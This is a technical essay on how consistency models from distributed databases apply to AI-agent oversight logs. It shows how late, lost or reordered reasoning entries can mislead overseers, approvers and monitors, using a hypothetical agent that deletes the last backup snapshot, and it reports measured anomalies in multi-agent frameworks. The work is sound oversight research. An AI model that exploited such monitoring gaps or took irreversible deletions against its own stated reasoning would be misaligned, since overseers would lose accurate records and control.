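Under sequential consistency, the result is the same as if all the operations had run one at a time, in a single order that preserves the order of each process's operations. Viotti and Vukolić express it as three conditions that must all hold: a single order, PRAM, and read results that fit the single order.

Two overseers can no longer see r3 and a1 in different orders. But the system is free to choose r1, r2, r3, a1, and then both overseers will agree on the misleading list. What helps is to record the reads as well as the writes. When the action stream read the trace, it found r1 and r2 but not r3, so its read must come between r2 and r3:

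r1, r2, *action stream reads the trace*, r3, a1

Anyone can now see where the basis for a1 ended, even though r3 appears above a1. Recording reads separately also makes it possible to list AsyncLLM's simultaneous streams, which match no sequential run of the model, without implying influence that didn't exist.

The single order may reach the overseer very late. Jepsen's *Sequential Consistency* notes that a process may read "arbitrarily stale state". An overseer whose screen has been stuck at r1 for an hour still has a sequentially consistent view. The view contains nothing false, but the overseer can't tell from it that S is gone.

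This becomes a problem when the overseer learns about the deletion from another source. Suppose the cloud provider emails the overseer that S no longer exists. The overseer refreshes the screen, sees only r1, and concludes that somebody other than the agent deleted the snapshot. Lamport described a similar anomaly, in which a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another computer. The system may order the second request before the first because it has no record of the call.

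Linearizability prevents this. Each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its start and its end, so an operation that finishes before another begins also comes before it in the order. If the agent finished writing a1 to the log before the overseer pressed refresh, the refresh has to show a1. This helps only if the agent writes the log entry before it sends the command. Otherwise, the provider's email can arrive before a1 is in the log, and a linearizable log will correctly show no deletion.

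A less demanding remedy, which Lamport suggested for the telephone call, is to pass the missing information along. The provider's email could include the position of a1 in the log, and the screen could then show the overseer that it hasn't reached that position yet. Lamport's other remedy is to synchronise the physical clocks so closely that they disagree by less than the shortest time a message takes.

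One of the agent's streams can also affect another without the record showing it. Babaoğlu and Marzullo give the example of a steam pipe that bursts. One sensor detects the rupture, and a second, further along the pipe, detects the drop in pressure. The second sensor's report reaches the controller first, so the controller applies more heat. When the report of the rupture arrives, it looks as if the heat burst the pipe. The rupture affected the second sensor through the pipe, and no message recorded that.

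Files, disks and cloud accounts can be hidden channels, like the pipe. Suppose the reasoning stream lists the snapshots, finds S missing and writes r4, "S is gone". Then a1 has influenced r4 through the provider's servers. Without a record of that influence, a causally consistent screen may show r4 before a1, as though S had vanished before the agent touched it. Babaoğlu and Marzullo recommend ordering events by real time in systems with hidden channels.

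### Snapshots across several streams

Even linearizability does not guarantee a consistent screen because, as Jepsen points out, it applies to one object at a time. Suppose the trace and the action log are two separate objects, both linearizable. The screen's program reads the trace and finds r1. The agent then writes r2 and a1. Next, the program reads the action log and finds a1. The screen now shows r1 and a1 without r2, although each read was up to date when the program made it.

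Reading the action log first would avoid this mistake, because the trace would already contain the reasoning behind any logged action by the time the program read it. But this order would allow the reverse mistake. The program could find an empty action log and then a trace that includes r4, so the overseer would see "S is gone" and no deletion. Neither order is always safe, because reasoning leads to actions and the results of actions lead to more reasoning.

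(A snapshot in this sense is a record of the state of all a system's processes, not a copy of a disk like S.)

The standard solution starts from the idea of a cut, which takes some initial part of each process's history. A cut C is consistent if, whenever it contains an event, it also contains everything that happened before that event:

if e ∈ C and e′ → e, then e′ ∈ C.

With three trace entries and one action, there are eight possible cuts. Two are inconsistent because they contain a1 but not both r1 and r2. Causal consistency allows exactly the other six.

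Babaoğlu and Marzullo show how an inconsistent cut can mislead a monitor. In their example, three servers send each other requests and wait for the replies. A monitor asks each server for its state, but the answers come from different stages of the run. One server's answer includes a request that its sender's answer doesn't show as sent. Combined, the answers show each server waiting for the next in a circle, so the monitor reports a deadlock that never occurred. The overseer who saw r3 beside a1 made the same kind of error and found a conflict that the agent never had.

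The Chandy–Lamport protocol, which Babaoğlu and Marzullo also explain, produces consistent snapshots without stopping the system. The monitor sends a marker. When a process first receives the marker, it records its own state and forwards the marker to every process it can reach. It then records whatever arrives on each of its other incoming channels until the marker arrives on that channel. The protocol requires each channel to deliver messages in order.

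The system may never have been in the recorded state. If the agent wrote r3 a second before a1, a snapshot could still contain r1, r2 and a1 but not r3. Slightly different timing would have produced that state without changing which events influenced which. An overseer can use the snapshot to learn which reasoning preceded the deletion, but shouldn't conclude from it that the agent deleted S before writing the warning.

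### What survives a broken connection

In Jepsen's hierarchy of models for single operations, linearizability implies sequential consistency, which implies causal consistency. Causal consistency implies both PRAM and writes follow reads, and PRAM implies the other three session guarantees.

The table shows what a refresh could return after the agent has written all four entries, assuming the overseer reads both logs together. "Sticky" means a reader must stay with the same server.

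| Model | Possible sets, out of 16 | When servers cannot reach each other |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual consistency | 16 | Keeps working |
| PRAM | 8 | Keeps working, if sticky |
| Causal consistency | 6 | Keeps working, if sticky |
| Sequential consistency | 5, once the system has fixed the order | Some or all servers stop |
| Linearizability | 1 | Some or all servers stop |

Of the session guarantees, read your writes needs a sticky connection and the other three do not.

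In *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)*, Attiya, Enea and Román-Calvo (2025) call a system available if every replica can answer immediately, without waiting for messages from the others. They prove that, roughly, a consistency model allows this exactly when it doesn't depend on a single order for all operations. Servers that only exchange messages can work out which events could have influenced which, but they have to coordinate to agree on an order for concurrent events.

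One of their test programs closely matches the agent's case. The reasoning stream writes r3 and then checks the action log for the deletion, while the action stream writes a1 and then checks the trace for objections. If the streams use different replicas, the connection between the replicas is down, and both must answer immediately, neither check finds anything. No single order of these operations could produce that result, because whichever write came first would be found by the other stream's check. Sequential consistency would therefore guarantee that at least one stream found the other's write, but only if the replicas could communicate.

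Attiya and colleagues use a longer version of the program, with K writes in each stream, to show that bounded staleness isn't available either when the bound is a number of missed writes. A time limit also fails when an outage lasts longer than the limit. Viotti and Vukolić mention a partial remedy, in which each process regularly sends a short message called a beacon. If the beacons stop, the reader has reason to suspect that updates are missing.

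The usual preference for availability may not suit an overseer. An online shop loses sales when it stops responding, so its owners may accept slightly old data to keep it running. A causally consistent screen also keeps working through an outage, but it keeps showing the old entries, and the overseer may conclude from the lack of new ones that the agent is idle. If the screen failed to load instead, the overseer would at least have a reason to ask why.

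Almeida describes another compromise. A system that never makes its users wait has to give up one of three properties: a single agreed order, seeing one's own writes immediately, or a past that never changes once read. The consistent prefix model gives up seeing one's own writes immediately. Readers see an initial part of the agreed order, which may be out of date but never has gaps. This sacrifice matters very little when the agent only writes and the overseer only reads, because the overseer has no writes of its own to see, and the agent's streams work from their own context and don't need to read their entries back from the log.

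### Possible influence and recorded dependence

All the models that involve causality share a limit with happened-before, which can rule entries out of the basis but can't confirm that they belong to it. In Schwarz and Mattern's *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, an event "knows about" everything that happened before it. For the three-hundredth tool call in a plain agent loop, this includes the whole transcript up to that call, even text no longer in the context. Under causal consistency, the overseer receives all of it in order, with no indication of which parts belonged to the basis.

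Bailis, Fekete and Ghodsi (2012) address a related problem in databases. In *The potential dangers of causal consistency and an explicit solution*, they argue that tracking every possible influence does not scale, and they propose explicit causality, in which the application declares the dependencies that matter. On a discussion site, for example, a reply might depend on the post it answers and not on everything its author had read that day.

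An agent's record needs explicit dependencies for a different reason, to identify the basis. A context log records some of these dependencies automatically, but somebody must declare a narrower link, such as one from r1 to the choice of S. If the model declares it, the declaration is also generated text, which the overseer has reason to doubt.

Delivering only the declared dependencies, as a database might do to save work, would also be risky. If the agent declared r1 but omitted r2, the system could show a1 without r2, and the overseer would never learn that the declaration was incomplete. It is safer to use the happened-before relation to determine what the overseer receives, and the recorded basis only to mark the relevant entries.

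### Effects outside the record

In a database, the write is usually the event that matters, and the system can hide it from readers until the replicas are ready. An entry in an agent's action log instead describes an event that happens elsewhere. Consistency models restrict when the overseer may see a1, but not when the provider deletes S.

A linearizable log would show r3 to the overseer as soon as the agent had written it, but S could already be gone by then. Causal order can even make it harder for an overseer to intervene, because if r2 is late, the screen holds back a1 until r2 arrives, while the deletion goes ahead. An overseer who might still be able to cancel the command would do better with a screen that shows a1 immediately and labels it "reasoning still arriving".

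To delay the deletion itself, the developers would also have to make the tool read the record. For instance, they could block a1 until the tool has read an approval that refers to r1 and r2. This gate would delay both the command and the overseer's screen.

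## Which monitoring claims survive late, missing or reordered reasoning

Making an action wait slows the agent, and an overseer can make many useful claims about the agent without doing so. "The trace mentions deleting S" is true as soon as r2 arrives, and stays true whatever entries arrive later. But an overseer who has read only r1 and r2 might believe that "the agent never considered the backup", which r3 shows to be false.

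### The CALM theorem

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains the difference with two database problems. In both, several machines each hold some of the facts and send them to each other. The question is whether the machines also need coordination, meaning that one must wait for the others to confirm something.

Deadlock occurs when transactions wait for each other in a circle and none can finish. A machine that finds such a circle can report it immediately, because further facts may reveal more circles but can't rule this one out. Garbage collection deletes objects that nothing refers to any more. A machine that has found no path to an object can't safely delete it until it has checked with every other machine, because one of them may have found a path.

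A program P is monotone if more input never removes an answer:

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T).

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program can run consistently without coordination exactly when it is monotone. "Consistently" means that the final output is the same however the network delays or reorders messages. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the output is up to date at any given moment.

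One direction is easy to see. If the program is monotone, each machine can output whatever follows from the facts it has. It never has to retract anything, and once every machine has all the facts, their outputs are the same.

For the other direction, suppose a program works without coordination, and x is one of its answers to the input S. Then some way of dividing S among the machines lets one of them, M, produce x before it receives any messages. Now suppose the input grows to T, the extra facts go to another machine, and the network is slow. M has the same facts as before, so it produces x again and can't retract it. If the program is correct, x must also be an answer to T, so more input never removes an answer. *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) proved a formal version for networks of database programs.

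The deadlock example is compatible with Babaoğlu and Marzullo's, in which a monitor reported a deadlock that never occurred, because the two systems differ. Hellerstein and Alvaro's machines only add facts about who is waiting. Babaoğlu and Marzullo's servers also receive replies and stop waiting, so an old report may no longer hold. Once server 1 gets its reply and stops waiting, "server 1 is waiting" is false, but "server 1 began waiting at noon" is still true. Likewise, "the agent wrote that it would delete S" is a monotone claim, unlike "the agent intends to delete S."

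Monotone claims also need an append-only record. AOSpec deletes any continuation it based on a wrong prediction, so a live reader could see a mention of X and then find it gone. Storage systems often avoid this problem with tombstones, markers showing that an item no longer counts. If a display kept the discarded continuations and marked them this way, "one continuation mentioned X" would stay true.

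### Provisional and final answers

The original theorem covers a narrow class of programs, and it shows only that a non-monotone program needs coordination somewhere. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) goes further on both points. It describes any system by a table of the outputs the system may give for each input, and it orders inputs and outputs separately. A later input extends an earlier one if it contains everything in the earlier one, and a later output extends an earlier one if it keeps every claim in the earlier one.

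If the system has only one permitted output f(i) for each input i, the condition for consistency is that f(j) extends f(i) whenever j extends i. If the system may choose among several outputs, the condition is stricter. Whatever outputs it could have given so far, some output it may give later must extend all of them.

Hellerstein illustrates this with an election in which three people vote for a or b. After one vote for each, the registrar announces that there is no winner. If that means "no winner yet", a or b can still win without contradicting it. If the announcement is final, the registrar has to close the polls and refuse the third ballot. Hellerstein calls the final announcement a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out outcomes that were still possible. Locks and voting protocols enforce commitments.

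The message "No mention of a backup" on an overseer's screen is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the two entries received don't mention a backup, which the screen can show at any time. It can also mean that the agent hasn't mentioned one, which requires a guarantee that no earlier entry is still on its way. Designers should word such messages carefully, since most readers will probably assume the second meaning.

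*Complete CALM* lists three common kinds of output that need a commitment, and an overseer could produce all of them:

- **Putting concurrent events in order.** "The agent wrote r3 before it issued a1" does this, because neither event happened before the other.
- **Choosing among competing values.** An overseer does this by picking one of AOSpec's live continuations as what the agent really thinks.
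- **Excluding input before it arrives.** "The agent never mentioned a backup" excludes an entry that may only be late.

### True, false and unknown

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, describe a monitor that checks rules such as "the bank must report any transaction over $2,000 within three seconds". The messages it reads can arrive in any order, and some may never arrive, so it avoids premature answers by having a third verdict, "unknown".

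The monitor combines verdicts cautiously. "A and B" is false as soon as A is false, even if B is unknown, and "A or B" is true as soon as A is true. Otherwise an unknown part usually leaves the whole unknown. Replacing an unknown part with true or false can settle an unsettled result but can never reverse a settled one. Basin and colleagues prove that the same holds for their whole rule language, including rules about time. If the monitor's knowledge grows from u to v, then

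verdict(u) ≤ verdict(v),

where "unknown" ranks below both "true" and "false", and neither of those ranks below the other. A settled verdict also matches the verdict on the full run, provided the messages are accurate. The monitor can therefore handle non-monotone claims safely, because it answers "unknown" until nothing still missing could change the answer.

To do this, the monitor tracks gaps, which are periods where it may be missing events. It starts with a single gap that covers all of time. A message about an event at second 3 splits that gap into the time before second 3 and the time after. Each component of the system numbers its events, so if events 2 and 3 have arrived, no event from that component is missing between them. The monitor closes a gap once the numbering shows that no component has a missing event in it. A component that has been idle can send an "alive" message with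 its current event count. The gap after the latest event never closes, because more events may still occur.

The snapshot example uses the same times as earlier: r1 at second 0, r2 at second 1, a1 at second 2 and r3 at second 3. The reasoning stream and the action stream each have their own numbering, starting from 1. The messages arrive in the order r3, a1, r2, r1.

| Latest arrival | Gaps left, in seconds | "The trace mentions a backup" | "The trace mentions deleting S" | "No mention of a backup before a1" |
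|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All of time | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| r3 | 0 to 3; after 3 | True | Unknown | Unknown |
| a1 | 0 to 2; 2 to 3; after 3 | True | Unknown | Unknown |
| r2 | 0 to 1; 2 to 3; after 3 | True | True | Unknown |
| r1 | 2 to 3; after 3 | True | True | True |

After the second arrival, the overseer has the misleading pair r3 and a1. A monitor without an "unknown" verdict might treat the missing entries as nonexistent. It would then report that the agent hadn't mentioned a backup before a1, which happens to be right, and that the trace never mentioned deleting S, which is wrong. The overseer couldn't tell from the screen which report to trust.

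When r2 arrives, the monitor has reasoning entries 2 and 3, so it is missing no reasoning between seconds 1 and 3. It can also confirm that a1 was the first action, which rules out an unseen action between seconds 1 and 2. The agent may still have acted again after a1, between seconds 2 and 3. An "alive" message sent at second 3 could rule that out if the action count was still 1. When r1 arrives, the record up to a1 is complete and the monitor can decide the last claim.

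A settled verdict is final but can still be wrong. This monitor orders events by their timestamps, so a late stamp on a1 would have made it conclude permanently that the agent mentioned the backup before a1. Basin and colleagues argue that synchronised clocks are accurate enough for checking many deadlines, but an overseer who wants to know what an action was based on needs vector clocks. Basin and colleagues also assume that the components report honestly. With an agent, a program also has to decide whether each entry "mentions a backup", and if it misreads r1, the final verdict may be wrong.

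The monitor sometimes gives its answer later than logically necessary. For example, the rule "p always holds, and p eventually fails" can never be satisfied, but the monitor returns "unknown" until p first fails. No program could always give the earliest possible answer for this rule language, because it would have to recognise every contradictory rule, which is undecidable.

The monitor also doesn't wait to sort its messages first. If p must hold for the next three seconds and it fails after one, the monitor reports the failure as soon as it processes that event. MonPoly, an older tool that needs messages in order, reports it only after receiving an event from after the three seconds are over. MonPoly was up to about a thousand times faster on rules that involve data such as customer names, but the new prototype still handled hundreds of events per second with such rules and thousands with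 simpler ones. That should be enough for an agent that writes a few entries per second.

### Sealed prefixes

A sealed prefix is an initial part of a record together with a statement that no earlier entry is still to come. If the prefix before a1 consists of r1 and r2, an overseer who has both entries can settle the claim about the backup by reading them:

no mention before a1 = (r1 doesn't mention it) and (r2 doesn't mention it).

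Later entries fall outside the prefix and can't affect the result. Because of the seal, the claim covers only two known entries instead of everything the agent might have written.

Hellerstein and Alvaro describe the same trick in an online shop. Several servers record what a customer puts in a shopping cart, and the checkout request may reach one of them before the last item does. The customer's browser can attach a manifest to that request, listing every earlier change to the cart. The server then delays the checkout until it has processed everything on the list.

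The vector clock on a1 already works as a manifest. Its 2 for the reasoning stream means that exactly two trace entries, r1 and r2, happened before a1. With vector clocks in the log, an overseer can therefore check whether it has every trace entry that happened before an action, without any extra messages. A claim about the whole trace up to a certain time, such as "no mention of a backup before noon", still needs a message in the reasoning stream confirming that no other entries were written by then.

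Such a statement is a commitment, but the streams needn't wait for each other to make it. *Complete CALM* shows that if only one participant may make a decision, it can do so alone, because no other participant can make a conflicting one. The program that runs the reasoning stream numbers the entries, so it can seal them by itself.

The overseer needs a seal from every stream, so it must know which streams exist. Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows all the components, or that new ones register before they start. In AsyncLLM, developers can define any number of streams, so the missing mention could be in an unregistered stream. The seal also has to cover the right text, because a seal on a summary establishes only what the summary mentions.

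Other results support the view that knowledge of absence can replace coordination. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that some seemingly non-monotone programs need no coordination if the machines can conclude that certain facts don't exist. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) finds that part of the CALM theorem fails when machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast to each other. Non-monotone programs can then be coordination-free too, presumably because each machine knows at the end of a round that nothing more from that round is coming. Similarly, if a log delivered every entry within a fixed time limit, without exception, an overseer could treat its record of anything older than that limit as complete.

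Numbering entries reveals a loss only if a later entry arrives. If entries 1, 2 and 4 arrive, the overseer knows that 3 is missing, but if entry 4 is lost and nothing follows it, entries 1 to 3 look complete. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) therefore combines numbering with timeouts, which detect streams that have gone silent. When a missing event could complete the proof of a claim, the paper's monitor abstains, because a run in which the decisive event was lost can look the same as a run in which it never happened, and any definite answer would be wrong in one of them.

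*A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026) applies a similar rule to networks of connected devices. Its monitor changes "no violation" to "unknown" if there is a gap in the event numbers or the events are out of order. Overseers of agents could adopt this rule directly, so that a monitor wouldn't report "no violation" when some of the reasoning never arrived.

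### What each claim needs

The table lists eight claims and, for each, the weakest guarantee described so far that is enough to support it. It assumes an append-only record and an overseer who answers "unknown" until the necessary entries have arrived. "Before a1" and "followed" refer to Lamport's happened-before relation, not to clock time.

| Claim | Weakest sufficient guarantee | What can go wrong with less |
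|---|---|---|
| The trace mentioned X | Eventual consistency | The network loses r2 for good, so "mentioned deleting S" stays unknown. |
| The trace never mentioned X before a1 | Eventual consistency, with a seal on a1's past | The overseer sees a1 alone and reports that the agent never mentioned the age of S. Then r1 arrives. |
| a1 followed r2 | Eventual consistency, with a vector clock on a1 | The screen lists r2 and r3 above a1. Only r2 happened before a1, but the list doesn't show this. |
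| a1 relied on r2 | Eventual consistency, with a log of a1's context | The agent writes r2, drops it from its context and issues a1. The vector clock still puts r2 before a1. |
| The agent now intends X | Linearizability | Under sequential consistency, the screen stops at "delete S" after the agent has written "keep it". |
| The agent changed its mind after approval | Linearizability, with approvals and reasoning in one log | The log puts the approval before a change of mind that really came first. |
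| Two overseers saw the same order | Consistent prefix | Under causal consistency, one overseer sees r3 before a1 and the other sees a1 before r3. |
| The agent deleted exactly one snapshot in this run | Eventual consistency, with a seal on the whole action log | The overseer counts one deletion. A second one arrives an hour later. |

Five of the eight claims need only eventual consistency, usually with some extra information in the record. For these, a developer would gain more from adding vector clocks, seals and context logs than from switching to a stronger consistency model. The agent can keep working even if the overseer has to wait for an answer.

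"Relied on" in the table means only that r2 was available to the model, not that it made any difference.

"The agent now intends X" is the most fragile claim. The agent may write something else immediately after even a linearizable read, so the claim stays true only while the agent is paused. The claim also describes only what the agent has written, and the agent may go on to do something different.

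The claim about approval is harder than it looks. Suppose the deletion has to wait for a person's approval. The agent writes r3, "S is the last backup, keep it", at second 3. At second 4 the approver refreshes an out-of-date screen, sees only r1 and r2, and approves. Sequential consistency allows the log to record this order:

r1, r2, *approval*, r3

The approver approved a plan that the agent had already dropped, so the screen was at fault, but an investigator would conclude that the agent changed its mind after the approval. With linearizability, the refresh at second 4 would have shown r3. The claim needs such a strong guarantee because it depends on the absence of any earlier change of mind.

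### Who is reading

The right guarantee depends on the reader as well as the claim. Terry's *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball* illustrates this with a game that the home team is winning 5–2. The database stores the two teams' scores separately. A reader with strong consistency can only get the current score. A reader with eventual consistency can get any of 18 combinations, including a 1–0 lead for the visitors, who never led. A reader with consistent prefix can get any of eight scores, each of which was the actual score at some point in the game.

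People at the game need different consistency guarantees when they read the score. Even the official scorekeeper, who must have the current score before adding a run, needs only read-your-writes consistency, because nobody else changes the score. The same reasoning applies to the people who oversee an agent.

A **live approver** needs a linearizable read of the trace when it makes its decision, but can use a possibly stale view the rest of the time. Similarly, the umpire in Terry's baseball example needs the exact score only once, midway through the ninth inning, to decide whether the home team has already won. If an outage makes the read fail, the approver should refuse or wait, since an old view could be missing the agent's own objection.

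A **dashboard reader** monitors many agents, much as a radio reporter announces the scores every half hour. The scores can be out of date, but the reporter mustn't announce one that never existed or go back to an earlier one. Terry therefore gives the reporter consistent prefix and monotonic reads. A delay limit of less than half an hour could replace monotonic reads, since each report would then include everything in the one before. Causal consistency is a reasonable choice for the dashboard because it includes monotonic reads and never shows a deletion without the reasoning that preceded it. The screen should also mark concurrent entries such as r3 and show the time of its last update, so that a broken connection doesn't look like an idle agent.

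An **incident investigator** can wait. Terry's sportswriter looks up the final score an hour after the game, so a guarantee that reads are at most an hour out of date is enough to get it right. Eventual consistency would probably give the right score too, but without certainty. An investigator needs certainty and should wait for seals on every stream, after which the order of arrival no longer matters. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a monitor for systems of several language-model agents that can always determine whether the anomalies it checks for occurred, because it also works from a completed history. To explain an action, the investigator also needs the context logs.

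The **statistician** in Terry's example adds each final score to a season total. This requires a strongly consistent read of the score, or a long enough wait before reading it. The total needs only the read-your-writes guarantee, because nobody else updates it. A statistician who studies agents can use eventual consistency for figures that only grow, such as the number of deletions so far, if a rough lower bound is good enough.

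Rates need more care. Suppose the statistician wants the share of deletions in which the agent never mentioned a backup beforehand. Among the deletions already counted, late entries can lower the number of such cases but never raise it, so an incomplete record makes agents look more careless than they are. Counting only deletions with a sealed and complete past removes this error but may introduce another, because runs that crashed may never get their seals and are probably more likely to have gone wrong. The statistician should therefore publish the number of excluded deletions next to the rate.

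## Consistency failures measured in multi-agent systems

Nobody seems to have measured how often late or reordered reasoning misleads an overseer. The closest measurements are of agents that share memory and tools, where an old or misplaced entry misleads another agent. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) called consistency the most pressing open challenge for such systems and pointed out that nobody had formally defined it. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, has since published definitions and experiments in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*.

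### Read, generate, write

Khan divides each operation by an agent into three phases: the agent reads some cells of a shared memory and the list of available tools, generates text for seconds or minutes, and then writes its results to the memory all at once. Suppose a booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June, and the user moves the trip to 21 June while the agent is drafting a flight reservation. The agent books a flight for the 14th, although no part of the system has malfunctioned.

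This is stale generation. It occurs when another agent's operation j changes a cell that operation i has read, before i has written its results:

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i,

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. Khan defines three more anomalies just as exactly, and orders all four into levels. Each level excludes its own anomaly and those of the levels above it in the table.

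| Level | Anomaly it adds to the excluded list | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Anything below can happen. |
| L1 | Stale generation | The agent writes a result that rests on a value another agent has replaced. |
| L2 | Causal cascade | The system withdraws an agent's output but keeps a result that relied on it. |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | The agent issues several effects in one order, and they happen in another. |
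| L4 | Phantom tool | The agent picks a tool, and the tool disappears before the agent calls it. |

Khan chose the order of the anomalies from 24 possible orders for practical reasons, so their numbering doesn't rank them by severity. A system may well therefore prevent reordering without preventing any of the others.

L1 requires a value to be correct when the agent reads it and to stay correct until the agent writes. The date of 14 June was correct when the booking agent read it, but that alone does not satisfy L1. Likewise, a live approver's linearizable read may be out of date by the time the approver decides.

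### How often agents act on old values

Khan ran three small workloads with GPT-4o, 100 sessions each, and found stale generation in 100%, 1% and 35% of sessions. These figures mostly reflect how the workloads were set up. In the first, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either could change it, which guarantees stale generation. In the second, a planner finished before an executor started, which nearly rules it out. The setup left the outcome open only in the third, where three agents passed a support ticket along.

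Khan made two further checks that are closer to ordinary use, though they don't settle the rate. The first ran six scenarios, built on public templates for multi-agent systems, 100 times each. Stale generation appeared in 90 of the 100 runs of the one scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the other 500 runs. The second searched a public collection of 1,242 recorded runs. A program could convert only 600 of them into the necessary format, and none of those showed stale generation, but few had any shared memory that one agent read before another changed it.

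So the design of the system matters far more than the model. An agent has the vulnerable design if its action stream reads a trace that another stream is still writing, and the result of zero in 600 is little evidence that such an agent is safe.

Giving each agent its own area to write in doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't restrict what the agents read. *CoAgent* (2026) measured a case in which one agent was repairing a service while a second agent read the service's old, faulty state. Both agents did their assigned tasks faithfully, but the system ended up in the wrong state because of what the second agent had read.

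A stale value doesn't always change the result. Khan tested this by giving a model the same context twice, once with the old value and once with the new. In a controlled task where the model assigned a priority to a ticket, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. Khan also tested situations taken from the earlier sessions. Of the 143 anomalies in the editing workload, the stale value changed the result in all 43 for the reviewer and in none of the 100 for the editor, who wrote a definition without needing what was there before. For an engineer who could also read the ticket, the result changed in 18 of 33 cases.

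### What prevention cost

Khan compared two preventive methods with an unguarded system in 900 sessions with GPT-4o and 900 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With locking, an agent reserves the cells it needs before reading them. With snapshot isolation, agents work freely, and the store rejects a write if the values it was based on have changed. In the GPT-4o sessions, locking eliminated stale generation. Snapshot isolation left it in 3 of the 100 ticket sessions, because the store checked only operations that wrote something. In those three, an agent read the first version of a ticket, wrote nothing, and passed its conclusion on. The same check could miss a stale verdict from a monitor that reads the trace but writes nothing to the shared store.

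Snapshot isolation cost no more than the unguarded system as far as this comparison could detect. A later analysis of matched sessions found about 8% more tokens on one workload. Locking was also cheap on two of the workloads, but on the ticket workload it raised the cost by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude, and Claude's median session took 21.4 seconds instead of 10.5. In a stress test with GPT-4o-mini, the extra tokens grew in proportion to the share of rejected writes:

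extra tokens ≈ 1.08 × rejection rate.

In other words, each rejection cost roughly one repeated generation.

These results probably understate the overhead of prevention. In the editing workload, both methods discarded the reviewer's write in every session, and token counts don't include the value of a lost review. In the overhead analysis, Khan also calls the method *serializable* snapshot isolation, a stricter version that checks every operation, but says elsewhere that the pilot didn't implement that version. The overhead figures from the 900 sessions therefore most likely belong to the version with the 3% gap.

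In the test of L2, a planner wrote a one-line plan for an ambiguous ticket, an executor read the plan and wrote a result, and a supervisor could then retract the plan. Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models and replayed every session with and without the L2 rule. The supervisors retracted no plans with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 44.5% with Llama 3.2, for 120 retractions in all. The executor's result remained after its plan was retracted in all 120 cases without the rule and in none with it.

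That perfect score follows from the design, since the rule withdraws every result that depends on a retracted plan. The test does show that the rule runs on real models' output. The rule wouldn't have saved snapshot S, because withdrawing a log entry doesn't undo a deletion.

### Lost and reordered entries in deployed software

Some of these failures occur in widely used software. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, users could see the agent's to-do list during a run, but the list vanished when the run finished because a later step had overwritten it with an empty value. Khan reproduced the loss and showed that merging updates, instead of keeping only the latest, prevents it. The developers' version of that fix then conflicted with another component that defined the same list differently, and removing the fix brought the bug back. An overseer who treated the to-do list as the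 agent's plan would have found it empty at the end of the run.

Khan saw a similar loss in Letta, a system that gives agents lasting memory. In each of six rounds, four agents added their next steps to a shared plan at the same time, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error message.

The most important finding for an overseer concerns LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph starts them all at once. Khan gave models a task with five tools that had to run in order: create a database, update its structure, add data, build a search index, and open it to live traffic. The tools' effects and delays were simulated, but the framework and the models' requests were real.

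GPT-4o-mini requested several calls at once in all 30 of its turns, and the effects happened out of order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 requested several calls at once in 3 of 30 turns, with 2 reorderings. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one call at a time and had no reorderings. In some runs, live traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. When Khan gave every tool the same delay, the effects stayed in order, which confirms that differences in tool speed caused the reordering. Making each call wait for the previous one removed all 24 reorderings.

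In all 33 turns with several calls, the transcript showed the calls in the order requested, although in 24 of those turns the effects happened in a different order. LangGraph lists results in request order, not completion order. Even an agent that never reasons while it acts can therefore produce a misleading record if it is allowed to request several calls at once. The log needs an entry for each request and another for the completion of each effect, ideally written by the tool itself.

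### Checking a recorded history

Khan wrote a detector for each of the four anomalies. Each detector searches a list of operations for the anomaly's defining pattern. For each operation, the list gives the values the agent read and wrote, the times of both, the tools available at each time, and the order of the operation's effects. The detector for stale generation compares pairs of operations and the cells they share. Khan used Verus, a program that checks mathematical proofs about software, to prove that the detectors report an anomaly exactly when the list contains the corresponding pattern.

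For causal cascades, the proof covers a looser pattern. An ordinary log doesn't record which operations depended on which, so the detector flags any value that an agent read but no recorded operation wrote. It catches every cascade that leaves such a trace, but also wrongly flags values that were in memory from the start.

Suppose we apply the stale-generation detector to the snapshot example, treating the reasoning and action streams as two agents. If the action stream reads the plan for S ("delete"), the reasoning stream then writes r3 ("keep it"), and the action stream then issues a1, the detector would report stale generation, because the plan changed while the agent was writing the command. If r3 came after a1, it would report nothing. But someone would first have to decide that r3 replaces the plan in r2, since the trace only grows and never overwrites a cell.

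Testing a monitoring pipeline would also require new patterns, because Khan's concern agents that read and write, not an overseer's screen. One such pattern is a refresh that shows an action without its whole basis:

a1 ∈ V(t), but B(a1) ⊄ V(t).

To test the detectors, Khan generated 700 histories from seven scenarios, four with a planted anomaly and three without. This method would carry over well. A developer could delay, drop or reorder known entries on their way to the screen, mix in untouched runs, and count how many faults the pipeline reported. The proof covers only the search through the record, though, so a perfect detector given LangGraph's transcripts would have found no anomaly in any of the 33 turns.

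### Do agents break the theory's assumptions?

Khan gives three reasons why database theory doesn't carry over directly to agents, and also relies on an assumption that real agents break. All four problems are bigger obstacles to preventing a bad action than to establishing which reasoning came before it.

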